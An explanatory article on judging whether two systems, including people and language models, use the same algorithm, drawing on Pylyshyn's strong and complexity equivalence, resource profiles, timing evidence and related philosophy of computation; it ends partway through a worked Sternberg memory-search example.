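# How to Tell Whether Two Systems Run the Same Algorithm from Timing and Resource Use

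## What it means to run the same algorithm

Two systems run the same algorithm when they get from a problem to its answer by the same sequence of operations. The systems might be two computers, a person and a program that models the person, or a person and an AI language model. Identical answers do not show that two systems run the same algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same answers. Cognitive scientists have therefore looked for other evidence, much of it about resource use, meaning how much time, memory or attention a system needs and how that need changes from one problem to the next. Zenon Pylyshyn set out the reasoning behind this kind of test in publications between 1978 and 1984.

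### Function, algorithm and physical realisation

Scanning and halving are two ways to find a given name in an alphabetical list of 1,000 different names, and they always return the same position. Scanning compares the target with each name in turn, starting at the top. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, this takes about 500 comparisons on average. Halving compares the target with the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats this on the remaining names. It never needs more than ten comparisons, because ten halvings are enough to narrow 1,000 names down to one.

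Scanning and halving are two algorithms for the same function. A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs inputs with outputs, such as one name with position 12 and another with position 640. An algorithm is a set of instructions for working out the output from the input. Following the instructions takes no ingenuity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, and the school methods for addition and long division are familiar examples.

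The physical realisation is whatever carries the algorithm out. A clerk can search a printed list by halving it with two bookmarks, and a laptop can do the same with two stored numbers. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a condition for when a physical system implements a computation. We must be able to sort the system's physical states into types and match each formal state of the computation with one type, so that whenever the computation goes from one formal state to another, a physical state of the first matching type causes one of the second. Suppose the search has narrowed to names 501 to 749. The clerk's two bookmarks mark that range, and their position causes the clerk to open the list at name 625. The laptop stores the range as two patterns of electric charge, which cause the processor to fetch name 625. The clerk and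 the laptop have almost nothing physical in common, yet both satisfy the condition for the halving algorithm.

The three levels call for different kinds of explanation. Pylyshyn illustrates this in *What is Cognitive Science?* with questions about a calculator. If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation has to describe the algorithm. If it is unusually quick at the logarithm of 1, perhaps the designers stored that answer in advance. If the last digit differs from the result worked out by hand, the likely cause is the size of the registers that hold the numbers. Register size belongs to the machine's functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations and resources from which its algorithms are built. In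 two of these cases, we can infer something about the calculator's method from its timing without opening it.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input in the task. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, splits strong equivalence into three conditions: the same mapping from input to output, the same algorithm, and the same architecture. A clerk who scans a list of names and a clerk who searches it by repeated halving meet only the first condition. A clerk and a laptop that both search by halving also meet the second. Whether they meet the third depends on what counts as a basic operation for each. If the clerk takes in a whole name at a glance while the laptop compares names letter by letter,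 one step for the clerk is several for the laptop.

The distinction entered the discussion of psychological models through the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *Psychological Explanation* (1968). Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wrote computer models of mental illness, cited Fodor for it in a draft chapter, *Analogy and Functional Equivalence* (1973). Colby and his colleagues had built PARRY, a program that conversed like a paranoid patient. In a test that Dawson describes, psychiatrists could not reliably tell PARRY's conversations from those of real patients. Colby asked whether this success implied that the program and the patients shared their underlying processes. He answered that tests of language alone provide evidence only for weak equivalence. He wrote that one would like to inspect the processes in a person's head as one inspects the instructions of a program, but nobody knew how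 to identify or count them.

Dawson shows how far the weaker relation can mislead with an older conversation program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966. ELIZA fitted the user's sentences into templates and turned them into replies in the style of a psychotherapist. Some users were hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum had not set out to model the understanding of language at all; he was using programming tricks. (Conversation stretches the definition somewhat, since no one can list the correct reply to every remark. ELIZA and a therapist match only in the loose sense that both produce replies a user finds suitable.)

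Colby treated strong equivalence as a matter of degree, which a model approaches as it becomes indistinguishable from its subject at deeper and deeper levels. That left him with the problem of how deep to go, which he illustrated with three short programs that all reverse the list A B C D. The first takes symbols one at a time from the front of the old list and puts each at the front of a new one. The second counts the list and then copies each symbol to its mirror-image position. The third calls itself repeatedly, each time with a shorter remainder, instead of using a loop. It moves the symbols in exactly the same way and order as the first, although it looks the most unusual on the page. The first and third programs therefore share an algorithm if we compare only what happens to the symbols, but not if we also compare how each program controls its repetition.

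Computing the same function has an exact meaning, but Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, noted that computer science had no well-developed theory of when two algorithms are equivalent.

In *Computational models and empirical constraints* (1978), Pylyshyn sorted the experimental methods for checking a program against a person into three groups. One of these, relative complexity, compares how demanding different problems are. At the time, he thought all these methods were relatively weak. He thought a theory was constrained more by requiring that the program could do the task at all, that it covered a broad range of tasks, and that it could be extended. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), he separated the mind's fixed capacities from the particular algorithms a person uses on a given occasion. He asked for independent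 evidence about each, because otherwise a theorist could adjust one or the other after the fact to fit any result. The 1984 book combined these two lines of work. By his own later description, it is mostly about what a theory must do to be strongly equivalent to the person it models.

### Why matching answers cannot settle the procedure

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, uses an example that he takes from Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One hypothesis is that it computes

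(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

for each input n. The product is zero for every n from 1 to 5, which leaves n itself. At 6 the product is 120 and the total 126. The hypothesis predicts 727 for the input 7 and 2,528 for 8, and we may suppose that the computer returns both. Then the programmer explains that the machine really computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n).

The formulas n and 2n − n give the same answer for every number, so no number of answers can show which formula a machine follows. A machine that follows the second must double n and then subtract n, while a machine that follows the first does neither.

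In this example, an observer who stopped after five inputs would have concluded that the computer repeats the number it receives. Finite data leave some doubt about which function a system computes, and more data can reduce that doubt. But even knowing the function completely would leave both formulas possible.

Flanagan was inclined to let it remain. He thought it was too much to require an explanation to describe the process that actually occurs, and he would have accepted either formula as a genuine explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that this confuses a formula as a recipe with a formula as a hypothesis about a machine. The two formulas are interchangeable as recipes, but as hypotheses they describe different states between input and output, so at most one of them is true of the machine. He therefore defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they are weakly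 equivalent, every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one intermediate state of the other, and the transitions between states also match. The two formulas are not strongly equivalent, because the state in which the machine holds 2n has no counterpart in the first procedure.

Flanagan's position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the computer's output. It is much less attractive to someone studying how people do arithmetic, or whether a model's success on familiar problems comes from a method that will also work on unfamiliar ones, because that investigator wants to know the procedure itself.

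Any computable function can be computed in indefinitely many ways, so there are more than two candidates. One easy way to produce others in the example is to replace + n with + (3n − 2n), then with + (4n − 3n), and so on. Nobody would propose most of these variants as theories. Choosing the simplest candidate would rule them out, but Buller objects that this assumes the brain uses only efficient procedures, which he considers improbable. Simplicity also does not help much with the pairs that matter in practice, such as scanning and halving, because scanning is simpler to describe but halving needs fewer steps.

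### Pylyshyn's proposal

Pylyshyn accepted that a psychologist has only behaviour to go on, but he gave different kinds of behaviour different roles in a theory. The model has to produce some of it, such as the answer a person gives. Other observations, such as the time the answer took, are indirect evidence of how the person produced it. He proposed comparing how resource demand changes from one input to another and disregarding the total. Total time depends on the machine, and in a person even on the strength and mass of the finger that presses the response button. The pattern of change depends much more on the algorithm.

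Suppose a fast computer searches a list of names by scanning, at one microsecond per comparison, and a slow one searches by repeated halving, at 50 microseconds per comparison. On 1,000 names, the first needs about 500 comparisons on average and the second about ten, so each takes about 500 microseconds. An observer who timed them only on that list could not tell them apart. On 2,000 names, scanning takes about 1,000 microseconds and halving about 550, because doubling the list adds only one comparison to the halving search. On a million names, scanning takes about half a second and halving about a thousandth of a second. The observer could also search for different names in the same list. The scanning time would rise steadily as the target moved from the first name to the last, but the halving time would not. If both computers used halving but one was 50 times faster, their times would differ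 on every list but grow in the same pattern.

The steps in such a count are primitive operations, which are operations of the functional architecture that are not broken down further at the level of the explanation. In the name search, the primitive operation is comparing two names. For people, researchers usually measure response time, or reaction time, which is the time between the presentation of a problem and the person's answer. The model must perform more operations on the problems where people slow down. Printing a predicted response time next to each answer is not enough because, as Pylyshyn points out, a program could calculate that figure by any formula that fits the data.

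He called two procedures complexity equivalent when their resource use varies with the input in the same way, and he held this to be necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Buller's formulas show why. If doubling and subtracting take the same time for every number, the second formula adds a constant amount of time to each run, so time varies with the input in the same way for both. Timing can still separate scanning from halving, where the number of steps depends on the input. Buller also has a more general worry, that evidence of this kind can favour one theory over another only if types of computational state correspond to types of brain state.

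### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a neural network that estimates how a text continues. A neural network is a program made up of a very large number of simple numerical operations, with strengths set by training. The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them using information from the surrounding text. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each possible next token. Software then selects a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so a long answer takes many passes.

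Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers measure the trace's length in reasoning tokens. This length can vary greatly between problems, so it is a natural candidate for comparison with human response time. But a reasoning token is a piece of written text, and it isn't necessarily a primitive operation.

Investigators must apply Pylyshyn's proposal in a fixed order, whether to people or to models. They first choose a standard of sameness, because the first and third of Colby's programs count as one algorithm or two depending on the standard. They then derive a resource profile for each candidate algorithm, which is a function giving the amount of time, memory or other resource the algorithm uses for each input. Doing this before looking at the data prevents them from inventing an explanation to fit the results.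 Next, they take the measurements and look for rival algorithms that would have produced the same ones. They must also justify the link between the quantity measured and the steps of the algorithm, since a stopwatch records time and not operations. For language models, they have to repeat each of these steps, starting with the choice of what to measure.

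## Choosing the standard of sameness and the basic operations

Colby's list-reversing programs count as one algorithm or two depending on how much detail we compare. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise rule can group together programs that express the same algorithm, even in different programming languages, and separate programs that merely compute the same function. The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a rule in a panel discussion on the future of logic.

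### Why "the same algorithm" has no exact boundary

Their first example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. The version people usually give today keeps replacing the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, and stops when a division leaves no remainder. For 1,000 and 3, the modern version takes two divisions, while Euclid's takes 335 subtractions.

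Competent people can disagree about whether the subtraction and division methods for finding a greatest common divisor are the same algorithm. The subtraction method is slower, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can carry it out, which are reasons to call them different. But mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. They also use that name for a variant that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple, even though on some inputs every intermediate number differs from those in the ordinary version.

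Describing both versions in terms of a simpler machine does not settle whether they are the same algorithm, because the answer can depend on the choice of machine. A Turing machine, for example, is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. If it represents numbers as rows of strokes, its natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction. The two versions can then become the same program.

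The second example is how Andreas Blass alphabetizes exam papers. He splits the pile into small stacks and sorts each by insertion, placing each paper where it belongs among those already in order. He then merges the stacks in pairs until only one remains. With 64 papers he would make sixteen stacks of four, but he chooses that size only for convenience. The method would be mergesort if every stack held a single paper, because there would be nothing to insert, and insertion sort if one stack held all 64, because there would be nothing to merge. A slightly different limit on the size of the stacks hardly seems enough to make a new algorithm, yet a series of such changes leads from mergesort to insertion sort, which textbooks treat as different algorithms.

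Shore asked for an equivalence relation, which must be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If a series of small changes connects mergesort to insertion sort, and each change leaves the algorithm the same, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm. We could avoid this by saying that the algorithm changes at a particular stack size, but we would have no good reason to choose one size over the next. The same problem arises in deciding how many grains of sand make a heap.

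Behavioural equivalence is one precise relation between programs. It requires two programs to have the same possible states, starting states and transitions. Blass and colleagues use it, but they deny that it captures the ordinary notion of the same algorithm, because the two versions of Euclid's method are not equivalent under it. They think the right standard depends on the purpose. A programmer with a small device may count memory use as essential to an algorithm, whereas a mathematician who uses the algorithm in a proof cares mainly about the idea behind it.

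Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, asks whether algorithms are mathematical objects, as numbers and sets are. Computer scientists talk as though they are, giving algorithms proper names and proving theorems about their running times. Dean calls this view algorithmic realism and concludes that it cannot be sustained. If Euclid's algorithm were a particular Turing machine, it would have an exact number of internal states, and nobody thinks the algorithm has such a number. He compares this with a problem the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised about numbers. Mathematicians can define 2 as a set with two members or as a set with one. Arithmetic works equally well either way, and nothing about the number 2 favours either definition.

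The usual response is to identify an algorithm with a class of equivalent machines or programs. Dean objects that computer science practice does not determine which machines or programs to include, or which relation should make them equivalent. Shore had hoped to avoid this choice.

### How the functional architecture sets the level

A psychologist who compares a program with a person wants to explain how the person reaches an answer, and this purpose makes the choice of level less arbitrary. According to *Constraining Functional Architecture*, the steps to compare are the primitive operations of each system's functional architecture. A calculator with a circuit that finds any remainder in the same fixed time therefore uses a different algorithm from a child who finds remainders by subtracting, because the child goes through steps to do what the calculator does in a single operation.

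Pylyshyn therefore distinguishes direct execution from emulation. An architecture executes an algorithm directly if, for each elementary step, it has a primitive operation that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. If it has to combine several operations to imitate one step, it is emulating a different architecture, and the algorithm belongs to that other architecture.

His example is hash coding, a way of storing a table so that a computer can go almost directly from a name to its entry. On a computer that can fetch an item from memory by its address, a lookup takes roughly the same number of steps however large the table is. A Turing machine has no addresses and must move along its tape. It could imitate every step of the method and return the same entries, but the number of steps would grow as the square of the number of entries, so the emulation would lose the property that distinguishes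 hash coding from slower methods. Searching by repeated halving also depends on the architecture. A machine that can fetch records only by name cannot halve a list directly, because it has no operation for finding which name lies in the middle.

People can emulate other architectures too. With enough paper and time, a person can follow the instructions of any Turing machine. Being able to carry out an algorithm therefore does not show that its steps are among the person's primitive operations.

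Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had to choose a level of description in their research on problem solving, published in 1972. They recorded people thinking aloud and graphed the successive states of knowledge that each person seemed to pass through. They looked for a small set of operators, or basic moves, that would account for the transitions. Pylyshyn draws on their work to warn against two ways of choosing operators badly.

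A model of a chess player can illustrate how operators may be too coarse or too fine. An operator called "find the winning move" would be too coarse, because it would contain all the thinking that needs explaining. Operators that shift the player's gaze between squares would be too fine. The order of the squares would look arbitrary until we learned that the player was checking whether a bishop was safe, and the list of eye movements does not include that plan. Newell and Simon allowed an operator to be as complex as the theorist liked, as long as it involved no further problem solving. Pylyshyn thinks this condition is too vague to apply, since we would already have to know when a person is solving a problem. Showing that the operator can run on a computer is necessary but not enough, because engineers choose a computer's operations for technical and commercial reasons.

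Facts about the brain can rule out some choices. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, discuss an estimate that a mental process lasting less than a second has time for only about 100 sequential steps. They apply it to a method of addition that repeatedly takes 1 from the second number and adds it to the first. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this method would need a million rounds. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied to the general argument by saying that the firing of neurons might not be the relevant event to count, in which case the estimate excludes nothing. Chater and Oaksford answer that even a limit ten or a hundred times higher would exclude many algorithms. Their answer is convincing for the million-round addition, but the limit can't distinguish between procedures that are all short enough to fit within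 it, as most serious rivals in psychology are.

### Testing whether an operation is primitive

Pylyshyn offers ways to find out that a supposed primitive operation has further steps, though he gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for being primitive. One way is to look for intermediate states, such as a partial result that a person mentions while thinking aloud. Records of eye and hand movements can serve the same purpose, and so can errors. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied children's subtraction mistakes and explained many that had looked random by breaking the skill into many detailed rules. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 35 to 42 − 17. That answer is hard to explain if subtraction is a single operation, but easy to explain if the child works column by column and has one rule wrong.

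Pylyshyn adds two general criteria. The first uses resource profiles. If an operation takes longer as its input grows, it probably contains repeated steps. The second is cognitive penetrability. A process cannot be primitive if a change in the person's beliefs or goals alters it in a way that makes sense given those beliefs or goals.

For Pylyshyn, the functional architecture must stay fixed when a person's beliefs change, because theorists use it to explain how a new belief leads to new behaviour. If the architecture changed whenever the person learned a relevant fact, theorists would need another explanation of how the fact changed it. Pylyshyn does allow illness and maturation to alter the architecture, and long practice may even turn a slow sequence of steps into a new primitive operation.

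Suppose a theorist proposes that people have a primitive operation for moving an imagined object, because they take longer to imagine it travelling a greater distance. An experimenter then tells them that the object is very heavy and cannot accelerate quickly. If they now imagine it moving slowly, the relation between distance and time has changed to fit what they were told. They have used their knowledge of how heavy things move somewhere in the process. The theorist can no longer treat the whole process as primitive, although it may still contain primitive parts.

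Visual illusions give the opposite result. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Pylyshyn (1999) points out in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* that measuring the lines does not make them look equal. Measuring changes the viewer's belief about their length without changing the process that produces their apparent length.

He uses such cases to argue that an important part of vision, which he calls early vision, is impenetrable. Psychologists had collected a great deal of evidence that seemed to contradict this. For example, people need a longer glimpse to recognise a playing card in the wrong colour, such as a black ace of hearts, so their expectations affect recognition. Pylyshyn replies that knowledge can influence where people direct their attention before early vision begins, and how they identify what they have seen after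 it ends. The dispute was hard to resolve because an experimenter observes a whole person, and a change in the person's behaviour does not reveal which component has changed. Early vision also shows that a process can pass the test without being simple, since it carries out complex computations to represent surfaces in three dimensions.

As Pylyshyn admits, these tests can show that an operation is not primitive, but they can never show that the analysis has gone far enough. A person thinking aloud may fail to mention an intermediate state. An experimenter may have changed an irrelevant belief or failed to change a firmly held one. Someone more ingenious may later find steps that others missed. Any claim of strong equivalence is therefore provisional. If a new experiment shows that a supposed primitive consists of smaller steps, the theorist has to rewrite the algorithms that use it and count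 their steps again.

### If a belief can upset digestion

Critics objected that beliefs affect too many things for penetrability to be a useful test, since if everything is penetrable, nothing counts as functional architecture. For example, news of a tax audit can make the stomach secrete acid, which alters digestion. Digestion then seems to be cognitively penetrable, so the test would wrongly class it with reasoning. The philosopher Georges Rey pointed out that the same could be true of anything people have learned to tamper with, including the reproductive cycle of chickens.

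Pylyshyn replies that the belief about the audit has no fixed connection with stomach acid. The news would probably affect someone differently if they had kept perfect accounts, had earned nothing that year, or thought that the tax office held audits to award prizes for bookkeeping. The effect depends on what the person infers from the news. He therefore breaks the explanation into three stages. First, reasoning leads from the news to another mental state, such as an expectation of serious harm. Second, that state reliably leads to a physical change, here the release of acid. Third, chemistry explains what the acid does to digestion. Only the first stage is penetrable. Digestion, considered as a process that turns food and acid into other substances, responds to the acid the same way whatever caused its release.

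Critics can still object that this requires judging which influences are of the right kind. Pylyshyn accepts that it does, but he says every psychological experiment with instructions requires the same judgement. Experimenters assume that participants respond to the meaning of the instructions and not, for instance, to their loudness.

The reply is persuasive for digestion, because physiologists can study stomach chemistry without mentioning anybody's beliefs. It is less helpful for a proposed mental operation, because the main evidence that a separate component exists may be the same behaviour that the belief has altered. A theorist defending a favourite primitive can always suggest that the belief acted on something else. Experiments that isolate the stages of a process can make that defence harder, and testing for penetrability does not replace them.

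### What each standard would count as success

Suppose a psychologist writes a program to model how a particular person finds greatest common divisors. A program that subtracts would meet the standard of weak equivalence even if the person divides.

Whether the same program meets Buller's standard, the one-to-one matching of intermediate states, depends on which states we list. Given 1,000 and 3, the subtracting program passes through 997, 994 and so on. If we list these states, the program fails, because they correspond to nothing in a person who goes straight to the remainder. If we record the numbers only when no more threes can be subtracted, both procedures go from 1,000 and 3 to 3 and 1, so their states match. Buller's definition is exact once we have a list of states, and Pylyshyn's functional architecture can supply that list. On Pylyshyn's standard, the model succeeds if it goes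 through the same steps as the person and those steps are primitive operations for both.

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* suggests another standard, sameness of causal organisation. Chalmers calls this organisation a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. To specify it, we divide the system into parts, list the possible states of each part, and give rules for how each part's next state depends on the present states of the others. A system must be disposed to make the right transitions even from states that never came up during a test, so going through the right sequence of states in the test is not enough.

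The clearest success by this standard would be a copy of a brain in which a silicon chip replaces each neuron and performs its function. The psychologist's program would succeed only at a coarser level of description. Chalmers recognises that a system has a causal topology at several levels. For the mind, he says, the relevant level must be detailed enough to capture what causes behaviour, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or something higher. If it is the level of neurons, his standard is far stricter than Pylyshyn's, because a program can share a person's primitive operations without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron. He also accepts that parts of any description will be arbitrary, such as whether writing a symbol and then moving along the tape counts as one transition or two. He thinks little depends on these choices, which may be true for deciding whether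 a system has a mind, but they matter to someone counting steps to compare them with response times.

Chalmers needs a stricter standard than matching outputs because he wants to show that the right computation is sufficient for having a mind. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table containing a suitable reply for every possible conversation. It could talk as a person does just by looking up entries, and Chalmers accepts that such a system might have no mental life at all. He adds that even if the right behaviour were enough for having some kind of mind, two systems could be disposed to behave identically and still differ in their particular mental states. In his view, most mental properties depend on causal organisation, so a system that preserves the organisation also preserves those properties.

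Pylyshyn's standard and a neuron-level version of Chalmers's may both seem hopelessly strict for comparing people with language models. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) take this view of Pylyshyn's standard in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They think a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, is unlikely to implement the same algorithm as a human brain, and they see no need for it to do so. They propose three grades of equivalence. The lowest is weak equivalence. The middle grade, which they call "strong", is a match on seven features of the process of solving a problem. The highest is Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which they rename "hard".

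Three of the features are making and revising attempts, returning to the same material over time, and tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too early. A solver should also respond to difficulties in the material, judge which problems are worth pursuing, answer other people's objections, and be changed by the work. Richardson and colleagues suggest using the same tasks to measure these features in people and machines. One task presents a problem with too little information to determine a single answer and tests whether the solver notices. Another presents an objection to the solver's answer and tests whether the solver addresses it or simply gives in. A solver could score higher than another for process even if its answer is worse.

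This standard is so broad that they regard a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site as going through the same cycle of trial and revision as a mathematician. But it will not separate two people who use different algorithms. One person could search a list of names by scanning it and another by repeatedly halving it, and both could show the same persistence and willingness to reconsider. If two systems matched on the seven features, we would know that they approach difficult problems in a similar way, but not whether they take the same steps.

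Their case against the stricter standard also concerns whole brains and whole transformers. It doesn't rule out asking narrower questions, such as whether a person and a model use the same algorithm to add two numbers. The answer might well be no, but investigators can look for evidence, including by intervening on the model's internal state.

Richardson and colleagues illustrate their grades with Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks, but Richardson and colleagues judge it to be at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. They cite evidence that slight changes of wording can alter what a task means to people without producing the same change in the model. They also cite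 a finding that Centaur often still fits people's choices after experimenters remove the instructions or replace them with misleading ones, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean.

These results cast doubt on Centaur's process, but the first is about outputs. If people change their answers when the wording changes and the model does not, the two are not even weakly equivalent on a task that includes both wordings. A system could match human choices on every wording and still use a different algorithm. A study by Milena Rmus and her colleagues, which Richardson and colleagues also cite, provides more direct evidence because it measured how participants carried out a task as well as what they answered. Centaur resembled people more closely than the leading AI agents did, but its behaviour was still distinguishable from human behaviour. Training a model on the process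 measures brought it closer to people on the training tasks but made little difference on new ones.

Timing evidence is most useful for telling whether two systems take the same steps. Once an investigator chooses a set of primitive operations, each candidate algorithm performs a definite number of them for every input.

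## Deriving resource profiles and comparing them

An investigator who has specified an algorithm and its primitive operations can work out its resource profile before collecting any timing data. Some features of the profile come from the algorithm and others from the machine that runs it. Pylyshyn separates the two kinds in *Constraining Functional Architecture* and bases complexity equivalence on those that come from the algorithm.

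His example is again table lookup by hash coding. On a machine with memory addresses, one analyst might count a lookup as three steps: calculating the address, fetching the entry and reporting it. Another might count the thirty small instructions inside those steps. Both would find that the count hardly changes when the table grows from 100 entries to 200. On a Turing machine that simulates the same method, doubling the table quadruples the count, however the analyst defines a step.

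The total number of steps depends on what we count as a step, but the shape of the relation between steps and table size does not. Pylyshyn regards that shape as essential to an algorithm.

Memory use can also distinguish programs that take the same number of steps. Colby's first and third programs for reversing a list move the symbols in the same order, so they make the same number of moves. But the third program calls itself, so on a machine that keeps a record of every unfinished call, it needs more memory as the list gets longer. The first program uses a loop and needs no such records. Pylyshyn later added error rates as a possible measure for people, assuming that a procedure with more steps has more chances to go wrong.

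### Collapsing a series of operations

Two programs can take different numbers of steps and still be complexity equivalent. Under Pylyshyn's rule, an unbranching series of operations in one program may correspond to a single operation in the other. The single operation must give the same output as the series for the same input, and every operation involved must use a fixed amount of the resource.

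For example, one program converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9, dividing by 5 and adding 32. Another runs on a machine with a built-in conversion operation. If each operation takes the same time for every number, both programs have flat timing profiles, and their running times differ by the same amount for every temperature.

A loop cannot collapse in this way if the number of repetitions depends on the input. Suppose a program adds up a bill one price at a time. After each addition it tests whether any prices remain, and it either goes back for another or stops. A bill with 5 prices needs 5 additions and a bill with 50 needs 50. Another machine might have a primitive operation that returns the total of any bill in a fixed time. The totals would agree, but replacing the loop with that operation would turn a rising profile into a flat one. (A loop that always runs eight times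 is harmless, because a programmer could write out the eight rounds in a row.)

The same restriction applies to recursive programs, such as parsers that call themselves when they meet one phrase inside another. Sentences with more nested phrases require more calls, so time and memory both vary with the sentence.

Collapsing every series that the rule allows leaves a flowchart that shows where the program branches and where it loops back. Pylyshyn describes complexity equivalence as a relation between such flowcharts. He mentions that methods Fosdick and Osterweil published in 1976 could reduce a flowchart to something like a standard form. Two programs with the same reduced flowchart are complexity equivalent even if one has much more powerful primitive operations.

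### Why rates of growth are too coarse

Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's running time by its order of growth, which is how the largest number of steps it could need increases with the input size, n, ignoring constant multiples. When n doubles, an algorithm of order n² needs about four times as many steps, and one of order n log n needs slightly more than twice as many. Here log n is roughly the number of times n must be halved to reach 1, so for 1,000 items n log n is about 10,000 and n² is a million.

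Many different sorting algorithms are of order n log n, so order of growth doesn't distinguish them. Pylyshyn wants a finer comparison because their resource use may also depend in different ways on something other than the number of items, such as how widely the values are spread. He allows an investigator to vary any property of the input, down to individual symbols. If the resource use of two algorithms changes differently between even one pair of inputs, they are not complexity equivalent.

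Pylyshyn's criterion distinguishes even a search that starts at the top of a list from one that starts at the bottom. In a list of 1,000 names, both need about 500 comparisons on average and 1,000 at worst, but a name in position 10 takes 10 comparisons from the top and 991 from the bottom. Pylyshyn notes that many theorists would call these the same algorithm, because they treat the order of a stored list as an inessential detail.

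Pylyshyn's other example is less reliable. He writes that merge sort and insertion sort are both of order n log n, but that only insertion sort's resource use depends on the values of the items. To check this, suppose each method sorts eight numbers. Insertion sort compares each new number with the largest already placed, then the next largest, and so on until it finds the right position. It makes 7 comparisons if the numbers are already in order and 28 if they are in reverse order. Merge sort, starting from single numbers, makes 12 comparisons in both cases and never more than 17. The arrangement of the numbers does matter much more for insertion sort, as Pylyshyn says.

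However, this version of insertion sort is of order n². Bender, Farach-Colton and Mosteiro (2004), in *Insertion Sort is O(n log n)*, explain why a quicker search for each position does not change that. If the program finds the positions by repeated halving, it needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons for 1,000 numbers. But it must also shift every larger number one place to make room for each new one, which takes about 250,000 moves if the numbers arrive in random order. Pylyshyn's figure is correct for this version only if we count just the comparisons.

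Bender and colleagues describe a variant of insertion sort whose total running time is very likely to be of order n log n. It inserts the items in random order and leaves gaps between them, so that each insertion moves only a few items. From time to time, it spreads the items out again. Ordinary insertion sort has no such gaps, and its order of growth already distinguishes it from merge sort. The two directions of search therefore better illustrate why Pylyshyn needs a finer criterion.

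### The problem and the procedure

Computer scientists also speak of the complexity of a problem, which they usually measure by the most efficient algorithm that solves it. The philosopher Pantsar (2019), in *Cognitive and Computational Complexity*, argues that this can misrepresent the work a person does. Researchers who measure mental tasks this way assume that competent people's methods are close to optimal. Pantsar accepts this assumption for adding whole numbers but not for mathematics in general. He answers the supporting argument that evolution has optimised human thinking by saying that mathematics is probably too recent for that, since the earliest known written numerals are only four or five thousand years old.

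Some of his evidence comes from the distance effect. People take longer to pick the larger of 4 and 5 than the larger of 4 and 9. They also take longer with 71 and 65 than with 79 and 65, although the first digits are enough to decide both cases. An efficient program would compare only the first digits, so it would take the same number of steps for both pairs. The usual explanation is that people automatically treat numerals as quantities and estimate their sizes, which are harder to compare when they are close. Training does not remove the effect.

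The measured profile for the whole task therefore differs from the profile of digit-by-digit comparison. Pantsar admits that in ordinary arithmetic the effect might only be interference on top of an efficient calculation. An investigator with only total times would need more evidence to separate the two.

People also add steps on purpose. A student may draw a diagram before proving that a continuous curve that goes from below zero to above zero must cross zero. The diagram helps most students understand the theorem, although it is not part of the formal proof and a theorem-proving program would probably gain nothing from it.

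We therefore have to derive a profile from a particular procedure, and one problem may need several profiles. Pantsar expects procedures to vary between cultures, partly because people learn arithmetic with different tools, such as an abacus or pen and paper. This complicates studies that average response times over many people. If half the participants use one procedure and half another, the average may not match either profile.

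The complexity of the problem is still useful for excluding candidates. If even the best algorithm for a function would take an impossibly long time, people cannot be computing that function exactly. Researchers often draw the line at polynomial time, where the number of steps never exceeds n, the size of the input, raised to some fixed power. Pantsar points out that this line is very generous in theory, since even an algorithm that takes n to the power of 99999999999999999999 steps counts as efficient.

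### Comparing profiles by their ratios

A candidate program's profile is measured in steps and a person's response times in milliseconds, so we cannot compare them by checking whether the values are equal. We could compare ratios instead, which would mean expecting a problem that takes twice as many steps to take twice as long.

*Constraining Functional Architecture* allows profiles to be compared only up to a linear transform. Two profiles match if multiplying every value in one by the same positive number, then adding the same constant to each, gives the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in this way. The multiplier allows for systems that work at different speeds, and the constant allows for fixed overheads, such as the time a person takes to press a button, which doesn't depend on how hard the problem is.

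For example, response times in Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment on memory search followed the line 397 + 38s milliseconds, where s is the number of items a person is holding in memory. Suppose a candidate program takes 10 + 2s steps.

| Items in memory (s) | Response time (ms) | Program steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 473 | 14 |
| 4 | 549 | 18 |
| 6 | 625 | 22 |

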